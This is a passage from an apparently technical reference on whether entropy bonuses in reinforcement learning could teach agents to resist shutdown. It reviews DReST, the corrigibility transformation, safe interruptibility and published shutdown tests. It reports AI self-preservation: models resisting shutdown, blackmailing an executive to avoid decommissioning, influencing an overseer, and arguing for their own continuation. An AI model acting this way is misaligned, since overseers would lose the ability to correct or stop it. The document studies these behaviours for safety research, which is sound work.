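Under uncertainty, an action usually changes the probabilities of several run lengths at once. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a rule called Neutrality+. Under this rule, an agent comparing two options that allow the same run lengths adds up the expected utility for each length without weighting it by that length's probability. The agent then behaves roughly as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it is shut down, so it has no reason to spend resources on delaying shutdown. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that ignoring the probabilities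 lets very unlikely run lengths dominate a decision, which could make the agent perform badly or resist correction.

An entropy bonus also makes an agent choose at random, but it doesn't make the agent neutral about how long it runs. Cullen and colleagues measure neutrality as the entropy of the run's length, in bits:

neutrality = −Σ P(length = l) log₂ P(length = l)

With two possible lengths, neutrality ranges from 0, for an agent that always picks the same length, to 1, for an agent that picks each half the time. In the switch example with R = 2 and a temperature of 0.02, the agent disables the switch almost every time, so its neutrality is close to 0 even though it acts completely at random afterward.

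### The DReST reward

To train agents to satisfy POST, Cullen and colleagues use a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent goes through the same environment many times in a row. Each pass is a mini-episode and the whole series is a meta-episode. In mini-episode i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length in the series, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by m makes the best short run worth as much as the best long one. The factor in front lowers the reward for lengths the agent has chosen too often and raises it for the others. For example, if λ is 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the agent chose the short run in both of its first two mini-episodes, then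 the factor in the third is 0.9 for another short run and 1.11 for a long one.

The agent can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best option is to pick each length with equal probability and collect as much as possible in each case. Thornley and several of the same researchers proved in an earlier study that any policy with the highest expected return does this.

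This reward is much more robust to a small entropy bonus than utility indifference is. Suppose two run lengths are available, the agent collects everything it can in either, λ is 0.9 and a series has 32 mini-episodes. An agent that picks each length half the time earns about 33 over the series, while one that always picks the same length earns about 16. That difference doesn't shrink as the temperature falls, so it limits how far a bonus for the longer run can shift the agent's choices. The table compares an agent in this setup with a soft-optimal agent under task-value compensation. In each row, the longer run carries the whole bonus from the switch example. The figures are approximate and were calculated for this reference.

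| Temperature | Entropy bonus for the longer run | Longer run chosen, task-value compensation | Longer run chosen, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.74 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 1.37 | Almost 100% | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.14 | Almost 100% | 54% |

A large enough bonus still overwhelms the DReST reward, as the first row shows, but annealing works here. Cullen and colleagues' theoretical argument also requires only a non-trivial amount of neutrality. An agent that picks the longer run 85% of the time has a neutrality of about 0.6, which might be enough.

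### The DReST experiments

Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small gridworlds, from 3×3 to 5×5 cells. Each run ends after a set number of steps unless the agent enters a cell with a button that delays shutdown. In one example, the run lasts two steps by default. The agent can collect a coin worth 2 in that time, or press the button to gain one more step and collect a coin worth 4. An agent with the ideal DReST policy would press the button half the time and take the better coin available in each case.

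The agents trained with PPO and A2C on 976 gridworlds for 100 million steps, using five random seeds. They were tested on 200 other gridworlds, none of them rotated, reflected or shifted copies of the training ones. Default agents, trained for comparison, received the plain value of each coin as reward. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that an agent collects, given the run length it chose.

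They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 written descriptions of similar choices. The model had to pick one of five options, such as pressing the button and collecting the more valuable coin. The 1,000 test prompts used larger coin values than the training prompts.

| Agent | Usefulness on test cases | Neutrality on test cases |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default | 0.667 | 0.000 |
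| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Language model, default | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Language model, DReST | 1.000 | 0.966 |

The neutrality that the agents learned in training carried over to unfamiliar gridworlds, although it fell somewhat from about 0.84. Cullen and colleagues report that DReST also increased usefulness there, by 11% for PPO and 18% for A2C (the averages in the table give 17%), which they had not expected. The default PPO agents had scored higher on the training gridworlds (0.947 against 0.886), so they seem to have overfitted. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random protects against overfitting, much as entropy regularization does.

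Cullen and colleagues used an entropy coefficient of 0.02 for PPO agents trained with DReST and 0.015 for those trained without it. They don't specify whether the entropy term entered the reward or the loss, but they used Stable-Baselines3, whose standard PPO puts it in the loss, so it was almost certainly an entropy cost. The A2C agents had an entropy coefficient of zero, and the language model had a KL coefficient of zero.

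The agents' neutrality came from the DReST reward, not from the entropy term. The default PPO agents were trained with an entropy term but showed no neutrality, and the A2C agents trained with DReST were slightly more neutral than the PPO agents trained with DReST, even though A2C had no entropy term. If PPO's entropy term had been a bonus added to the reward, one extra step with four equally likely moves would have been worth 0.028. By this reference's calculation, that would have raised the probability of the longer run from 50% to only about 51%. The experiments therefore don't test how well DReST works against a large survival incentive.

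In the language model test, the length of the run was fictional. The model's answer could have at most 50 tokens whichever option it picked, so a per-token bonus would not have favored pressing the button. Such a bonus could matter in an agentic task where delaying shutdown actually lets the model write more.

Cullen and colleagues also gave the fine-tuned models 100 prompts in which they could influence a human overseer to delay shutdown. The default models influenced the overseer 91% of the time and the DReST models 47%. In the example prompt, leaving the overseer alone gives a 90% chance of an early shutdown with 21 coins and a 10% chance of a late one with 46. Influencing the overseer gives a 25% chance of 8 coins and a 75% chance of 30, a slightly higher average (24.5 coins against 23.5).

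An agent that followed Neutrality+ would compare 21 + 46 = 67 with 8 + 30 = 38 and always leave the overseer alone. The 47% result is close to what a model would get by choosing at random. The training clearly weakened the tendency to influence the overseer, but the models may have learned to randomize whenever run lengths are involved rather than to ignore the chance of shutdown. Cullen and colleagues leave tests of Neutrality+ and of larger agents to future work.

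### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's method changes the reward so that the agent never gains by avoiding correction. It gives the agent a free way to reject any update to its goal, including a shutdown command. With each action, the agent also chooses whether it would accept or reject an update. The reward for action a is then

Q(s, a with updates rejected) + δ if the agent accepts updates

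Q is the predicted value of the action under the original goal, and δ is a small positive bonus. The discount factor for the new reward is zero, so the agent considers only the immediate reward.

Suppose an agent can unplug its off-switch but loses some reward by doing so. Under the original goal, it might accept that loss to keep running. But the prediction in the new reward is calculated as if the agent could reject updates without losing any reward, so unplugging the switch brings a loss and no gain. The prediction is also the same whether the agent accepts or rejects updates, so only δ affects the choice, and the agent accepts. Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible in this sense and leads to the same actions as the original goal until an update arrives, provided that preventing updates has no value in itself under the original goal.

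An entropy bonus mostly cancels out of this design. In the switch example, let c be the value the agent loses by disabling the switch. If Q is a soft value, accepting shutdown is worth 137.2α + δ, and disabling the switch while accepting updates is worth 137.2α + δ − c. Both include the entropy bonus from a continued run, which adjusts automatically with the temperature α. If Q leaves entropy out, the difference is still c. The agent's choice between accepting and rejecting updates depends only on δ/α. With α = 1 and δ = 2, it would reject them about 12% of the time.

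The bonus can still give the agent a reason to resist shutdown in two ways. If the training code adds it outside the transformed reward and discounts it at 0.99 as usual, the agent again loses 137.2α by shutting down. It could avoid that loss by rejecting the shutdown command, which forfeits only δ, or by disabling the switch, which reduces its reward by only c. To prevent this, δ and c must each exceed 137.2α. And if disabling the switch gives the agent more freedom at each step, a soft Q rewards that freedom. Going from the 70–10–10–10 split to four free actions is worth 44.1α, or about 0.9 at a temperature of 0.02, so the agent would disable the switch more often than not if doing so reduced its reward by less than 0.9. Leaving entropy out of Q removes this second incentive. These are this reference's calculations.

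Hudson tested the transformation in two gridworlds, using an actor-critic algorithm without an entropy term. In one, the agent earned a reward of 32 for reaching a goal but had to cross a tile that sent a shutdown signal 90% of the time. With δ = 8, agents given the transformed reward shut down in 89% and 92% of runs in the two versions where the signal was active, about as often as they received the signal. Ordinary agents shut down in 6% to 8% of runs.

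In the other gridworld, the agent picked fruit and could receive an update with instructions to leave unripe fruit alone. With δ = 2, agents with the transformed reward accepted an update in 95% to 98% of cases, compared with about 5% for ordinary agents. Giving ordinary agents a large reward for being updated also worked when fruit was plentiful, but the acceptance rate fell from 96% to 74% as fruit became scarcer.

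### Shutdown-seeking AI

Goldstein and Robinson propose AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Designers make such a system useful by putting obstacles in the way of shutdown and removing them once it has completed its tasks. For example, they might keep the shutdown button in a safe and offer access in return for work. If the system learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut itself down, so the goal also acts as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

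Soares and colleagues warned that an agent with a strong desire for shutdown would manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson reply that such failures end with the system switched off, so designers could learn from them and adjust the system's surroundings to make misbehavior a slower route to shutdown. They concede that the system may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, so it is not corrigible in general.

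Goldstein and Robinson suggest training the agent with a large reward for pressing its shutdown button. An entropy bonus works directly against this design, but the designer can easily counter it by making the reward large enough. In the switch example, the reward only has to be well above 137.2α. Unlike the compensating reward in utility indifference, it doesn't have to be exact, because the agent is supposed to seek shutdown.

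They also mention that other researchers have suggested giving the agent a negative reward at every step, so that it does best by stopping. This version is more fragile. With a penalty of 0.05 per step and four free actions, the entropy bonus outweighs the penalty at any temperature above 0.036, by this reference's calculation. SimpleChain has the same structure, so the SAC agent that failed to finish it was in effect a shutdown-seeking agent whose entropy bonus reversed its goal. If the button is in a safe, the same reversal would disable the tripwire, because an agent that learned to open the safe would no longer have a reason to press the button.

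## Whether a trained policy could extend the tendency to resisting interruption

According to premise 4, a policy trained with an entropy bonus would treat an operator's interruption like the endings it learned to avoid in training. Four things have to be true for this to happen:

- The bonus taught the policy to prolong its episodes.
- The habit outlasted the bonus.
- The policy learned to keep running in general, and not something local such as "do not fall".
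- This tendency is stronger than any later training to comply with shutdown.

There is good evidence that a bonus can teach an agent to prolong its episodes, since SAC did so in SimpleChain and SACLite did not. The evidence that the habit can persist is weaker and comes mainly from the BipedalWalker robot, which was still doing the splits after most of its bonus had gone. No published experiment appears to have tested whether such a habit is general or survives later training. The evidence on those two questions comes from theory and from tests of systems trained in other ways.

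### How a learner registers an interruption

Training code can either end the episode when the agent is interrupted or continue it while the operator controls the agent's actions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies the second case.

In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside, which is more valuable. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. The robot loses its reward for outdoor work when this happens, so it may learn to stay inside, although nobody meant to change its task.

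Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change of policy. When the operator sends a signal, the agent follows a fixed interruption policy, such as standing still, and later returns to its own. To the learner, those actions look like the agent's own choices. An algorithm is safely interruptible if repeated interruptions don't stop it from learning the behavior that would be best without further interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 extension to several agents, explains that agents should learn how the environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions.

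Whether an algorithm has this property depends on the target toward which it moves its value estimates. Two classic algorithms use these targets:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′,a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

If the operator forces the next action, Sarsa's target includes that action and its consequences, while Q-learning's target still uses only the best available action. Q-learning therefore still learns the correct values in the limit, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. To allow this exploration, Orseau and Armstrong let the agent ignore some interruption signals early in training and raise the probability of obeying toward 1 over time.

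Their small example shows how interruptions can bias Sarsa. With a discount factor of 0.5, an agent can stay in one state and earn 0.9 per step, or move to another and earn 1 per step. Moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If the operator forces a worthless action in the better state at least half the time, the value of moving falls to 1.75 or less. An agent that includes interruptions in its value estimates will then avoid that state for good, so it will never be interrupted again. Safe-Sarsa fixes this by computing the update target with a fresh action from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

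An entropy bonus doesn't have to undo this. In soft Q-learning, the target contains the soft value of the next state, which doesn't depend on the action taken there. SAC's target uses a fresh action drawn from its current policy, much as Safe-Sarsa's does. Forced actions should therefore not affect what either algorithm learns in the limit, at least when the learner can store a separate value for every state and action. An on-policy learner is different if it rewards the agent for the entropy of its actual behaviour, because a forced action has none. By this reference's calculation, with four free actions and γ = 0.99, a 100-step interruption that forces one action would reduce such an agent's return by 87.9α, even if the task reward stayed the same.

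However, if the code ends the episode at the interruption, even Q-learning's target includes no future value, so a soft Q-learner in the switch example would lose the full 137.2α. Orseau and Armstrong's proof for Q-learning also assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other, so it doesn't cover permanent shutdown. Hudson adds that the approach works only when the state space leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signal.

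A programmer might instead delete interrupted runs from the training data, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce its own bias. For example, if operators mostly stop runs that are going badly, the remaining runs make risky actions look safer than they are. The same concern applies to leaving cut-off responses out of the update when training a language model.

Orseau and Armstrong also modify an idealized agent to make it safely interruptible in a weaker sense. The agent learns to act well in any deterministic computable environment, and they offer the modified version as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. They leave open whether designers could make every policy-search method, a family that includes PPO and GRPO, safely interruptible.

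Even a safely interruptible algorithm addresses only part of premise 4. It keeps an agent from learning to avoid the interruptions it meets in training, but an agent that has learned to avoid other endings could still treat a new off switch as another ending to avoid.

### The case for a general tendency

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent performs well in training but competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. Hudson lists it among the reasons developers might need to correct an agent even if they specified its goal correctly. The standard example is the CoinRun agent described earlier, from an experiment by Langosco and colleagues.

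The same ambiguity can arise with survival. Suppose a hopping robot's episodes end early only when it falls. During training, staying upright and keeping the episode going require the same actions, so we can't tell from the robot's scores which one the network has learned. If it learned to keep the episode going, it might also avoid an off switch.

Krakovna and Kramar make this more precise by counting only goals under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. If an agent prolonged its episodes until the end of training, the goal of keeping running counts. If annealing led the agent to finish promptly, that goal doesn't count, because an agent with only that goal would have prolonged its episodes. Success in SimpleChain, for example, rules out that goal.

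In tasks such as Hopper, an agent could learn to keep itself running from the task reward alone. The entropy bonus is therefore most likely to make a difference when engineers don't anneal it to zero, or when the task gives the agent no reason to finish.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the assumption that training is equally likely to produce any of the compatible goals. A person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will also leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one. Thorstad argues that neural networks likewise learn features that carry over to new cases, so an agent could work out that it should honor an unfamiliar shutdown request.

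This is a strong objection to counting goals, but it doesn't settle what an agent with an entropy bonus would learn. If networks apply learned features to new cases, an agent that learned to avoid many kinds of ending might avoid unfamiliar kinds too. The variety of endings in training could matter a great deal. Cullen and colleagues trained agents that stayed fairly neutral about run length in unfamiliar gridworlds, and found that adding rotated, reflected and shifted copies of the training layouts greatly improved test scores. But the test layouts contained the same kind of shutdown-delay button as the training layouts, so the agents didn't have to recognize a new way of prolonging a run.

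Language models can extend a self-preserving tendency to arguing for their own continuation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on answers that treat its continued operation as worth preserving. One such answer, to the question "Are you alive?", is that the model is not biologically alive but that a shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. Another model then questioned the fine-tuned one for up to eight turns in scenarios about shutdown, replacement or migration. In one scenario, the fine-tuned model played a university help-desk assistant and argued clearly for its own continuation, without refusing or deceiving anyone.

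A tendency learned from answers to questions can therefore appear in new shutdown scenarios. However, the training answers stated why the model should continue. An entropy bonus only makes some actions more likely, so the model would itself have to form the general idea of continuing to run.

### The case against

Turner's objection that trained policies don't optimize reward applies here too. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* describes reward as a signal that the training code uses to strengthen the computations that preceded it.

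Turner's argument seems particularly strong for an entropy bonus. The code calculates the bonus from the policy's own probabilities, and the agent normally never observes it, whereas a coin is visible on the screen. A deployed agent is therefore unlikely to resist shutdown to collect more entropy. But it could still have a habit of avoiding endings, because training strengthened the actions that kept its episodes going. The argument doesn't establish how far such a habit would extend.

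Whether the tendency extends to resisting interruption depends partly on how the agent chooses its actions. A policy that maps observations directly to actions can keep a habit after the reward for it has gone, but the habit is tied to situations like those in training. For example, a robot that learned to keep its balance this way has not learned anything about off switches.

An agent that plans ahead predicts the state each action will lead to and looks up that state's value. If it can predict that an unfamiliar switch will end the run, it can apply what it has learned about endings to that switch. However, it has a reason to avoid the switch only while its value estimates still include the bonus, which they no longer do once the temperature has reached zero and the learner has updated them.

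This makes it harder for a habit to be both persistent and general. The agent most likely to keep an old habit is the least likely to apply it to a new switch. A habit could still be both, though, because a large network might combine the two ways of choosing, and its value estimates could stay out of date for states it visited only early in training.

An agent with a general tendency to keep running may still stop when asked. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that likes to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. He argues that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to shut down. A request changes the situation because it is evidence that continuing may do harm, and because the agent may care about human preferences. An agent acting purely from habit might ignore the evidence of harm, but developers could still train it to stop when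 asked.

### Shutdown tests on language models

The best-known shutdown experiment is by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and the models had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, each model received a message that running the command again would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

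Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports rates of up to 97% for some models, even with an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. The two accounts may differ because Palisade varied both the wording of the instruction and its place in the prompt.

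Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, report a similar experiment by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Their measure was stricter, because they counted anything other than immediately allowing the shutdown as non-compliance. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Condition | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
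| Advance instruction to comply | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes first, and how to comply | 100% |
| As above, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the model was unsure whether to finish the task or shut down. Its written reasoning supports this. Whenever it failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it wrote that it needed to complete its task or save its progress. In 89% of those cases, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. The clarified instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

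The last row of the table is the most relevant to entropy bonuses. A model with a general tendency to keep running should sometimes resist shutdown even when it has nothing left to do. Gemini never did so in 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini never did so in 500 runs each. By this reference's calculation, these results put the true rates below about 0.3% for Gemini and 0.6% for the other two, with 95% confidence. Rajamanoharan and Nanda caution that the models may have recognized the setting as artificial and could still have a mild preference for survival.

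In the discussion of their post, one participant distinguishes a model that avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the current task from one that training has given a general tendency to preserve itself. Another replies that the distinction matters little for safety, because a model could work out in each new task that staying on is useful. The distinction does matter here, because an entropy bonus used only in training could affect a later task only through a tendency the model still has.

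The results of a study by Anthropic are harder to explain by an unfinished task. According to *The Law of Stop*, leading models working for a simulated company blackmailed an executive in 79% to 96% of runs after learning that he planned to decommission them. Anthropic also tested the models without an explicit goal and with a replacement that had the same priorities. Most still resorted to blackmail, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post. Some reasoned that the company needed them, some distrusted the description of the replacement, and some simply stated that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic could not tell how much each reason contributed.

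Imitation of human writing is another possible explanation. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that longer prompts produced more self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, while restrictive prompts suppressed it in most. It attributes this language to the many human texts in which people plead for their lives. The finding fits that explanation, but a tendency with a different cause could also depend on the prompt.

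*Survive at All Costs* (2026) studied agents threatened with dismissal from a loss-making company and linked their misbehaviour to a self-preserving persona. The study suggests that developers could detect and reduce the misbehaviour using a corresponding direction in the network's internal activity. Such a persona could come from human text, later training or both.

### Requests during ordinary work

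Most of these tests centered on a dramatic threat. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (*ShutdownMod*, 2026) instead inserted shutdown requests into recordings of ordinary work. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on two sets of programming tasks and on recorded sessions with real developers. Each model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator. *ShutdownMod* included 63,000 tests, using six kinds of request and ten positions in each recording.

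Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% on the developer sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three. Some of these cases were mild. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses in the developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing shutdown.

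Doubts about whether the request was genuine explain part of the remaining non-compliance. In earlier runs without the signature check, the non-compliance rate on Terminal-Bench was 47.5% for Qwen and 23.0% for Fable 5. Suspicion can be appropriate, since Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 false shutdown requests that Biyani and colleagues hid in files and other data. But doubt doesn't explain all of the non-compliance, because 60.8% of the non-compliant responses in the developer sessions came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

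The other common reasons the models gave were that the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi K3 treated a token-budget warning that told it to stop as a reason to work faster. In all three settings, non-compliance was lowest when the request announced that the task had been cancelled. This is what one would expect if the models were mainly trying to finish their work, since cancelling the task should not weaken a general habit of keeping running. However, this evidence is only suggestive, because the cancellation message also differed from the others in wording.

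Biyani and colleagues note that their tests cover only goals given in the prompt, not goals acquired in training. The tests also don't give models a chance to prevent a request from arriving. Low rates of resistance therefore don't rule out every form of it, but they suggest that later training to follow instructions usually prevails in current models.

### Changes during training

According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues found that models stated stronger preferences for avoiding shutdown after more RLHF. The 2026 paper states that choosing to keep running in its own test does not demonstrate a self-preservation objective. An entropy bonus probably didn't cause the trend in the 2023 study, because RLHF typically uses a KL penalty, which tends to favor stopping early.

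In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan (2026) tracked OLMo-3 through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The rate of instrumental behaviours, such as self-preservation, deception and resistance to oversight, rose from 25.0% before this training to 46.1% near step 200, then fell to 11.8% by the end. In preliminary results for a 32-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%.

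This rise and fall could come from a habit the model learned early and lost later, but many other things change during training. Alparslan also warns that the judges agreed only moderately, so the absolute rates are uncertain. The results are still evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning always produces more instrumental behaviour.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models to decide whether a better-scoring system should replace an existing one. Each model decided twice, once as the existing system and once as the replacement. The self-preservation rate is how often a model favored itself in both roles. It ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and exceeded 40% for most models.

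The version of Qwen3-30B that developers had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length had a rate of 33.2%, compared with 76.6% for the ordinary version. Reasoning before answering may explain this difference better than anything the training taught the model about survival, because Migliarini and colleagues raised the smaller Qwen3-8B's rate from 41.6% to 85.6% just by switching off its reasoning. The test may also measure how strongly a model argues for whatever role it is given, since many models favored the replacement when assigned that role.

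None of these studies varies a regularizer while holding the rest of training fixed, and apparently no published shutdown test does. The models also differ in their data, instructions and safety training, and their developers often keep the details private. Comparing the models' shutdown rates therefore can't isolate the effect of an entropy bonus.

### An experiment to isolate the regularizer

A direct test could use small gridworlds like those of Cullen and colleagues, in which the agent sees how many steps remain until shutdown. The agent would collect coins and could end the episode by walking to an exit. Episodes could also end in other ways, such as when the agent falls into a hole, so that it could learn about endings in general.

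The experimenter would train three groups of agents, one with an entropy bonus, one with an entropy penalty, and one with no entropy term. For half the agents in each group, an operator would sometimes order a shutdown during training and reward the agent for complying. The code would record every shutdown as a terminal state.

The starting temperature would have to be high enough for agents with a bonus to prolong their episodes measurably, since otherwise there would be no habit to test. The experimenter would then lower the temperature to exactly zero and continue training until all groups finished their episodes equally quickly and their value estimates contained only task reward. Any remaining difference between the groups would come from what the agents had learned earlier, not from a bonus still present in their values.

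The final test would introduce two levers that the agents had never used. One would cancel an announced shutdown, and the other would do nothing. The inactive lever is a control, because an agent might pull any new lever just because of the randomness left in its policy.

An agent would also need to know what the levers do. If it ignored them out of ignorance, the result would be no better evidence about its tendencies than MuZero's indifference to being switched off. One could train a separate predictor on recordings of random behaviour that include both levers, then give all agents its forecast of how many steps would remain after each action, both in training and in the test. This makes it easier for an agent to learn a general rule such as "choose the action with more steps left", so a negative result would be especially informative.

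The experimenter would announce the shutdown after the agent had collected every coin in some runs, and while coins remained in others. The table shows how often agents should pull the cancelling lever compared with the inactive one under each hypothesis. Unless stated otherwise, it refers to runs with no coins left.

| Hypothesis | No shutdowns in training | Shutdowns in training |
|---|---|---|
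| Agents learned only local habits | No preference in any group | No preference in any group |
| The bonus taught a general habit, but training to comply overrides it | Only bonus agents prefer the cancelling lever | No preference in any group |
| The general habit survives training to comply | Only bonus agents prefer it | Only bonus agents prefer it |
| Entropy terms leave agents more random | Bonus and cost agents pull both levers more | Bonus and cost agents pull both levers more |
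| Agents resist only to finish the task | All groups prefer it, but only while coins remain | Same pattern, perhaps weaker |
| Agents learned to avoid the interruptions themselves | No preference in any group | All groups prefer it |

Each training run should count as one observation, because repeated tests of the same agent show little about how training varies. Suppose the preference for the cancelling lever varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. By this reference's calculation, an experimenter would need about 16 runs per group, or 96 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Most of the experiments described above used only five to ten random seeds, but the environments are small, so the extra runs should be feasible.

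To run a version with language models, an experimenter could train copies of one open model on long programming tasks, with entropy in the reward, in the loss or in neither. All three groups would have been trained on the same human text about survival, so imitation alone couldn't explain a difference between them. The experimenter could then insert shutdown requests as Biyani and colleagues did, both during tasks and after the model had finished them.

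Since current models rarely refuse such requests, this version would need many tests. Detecting an increase from 3.6% to 5%, for example, would take about 3,300 independent tests per group, again by this reference's calculation. The number would be higher in practice, because requests inserted into the same task aren't independent, and the experimenter would have to repeat the training several times.
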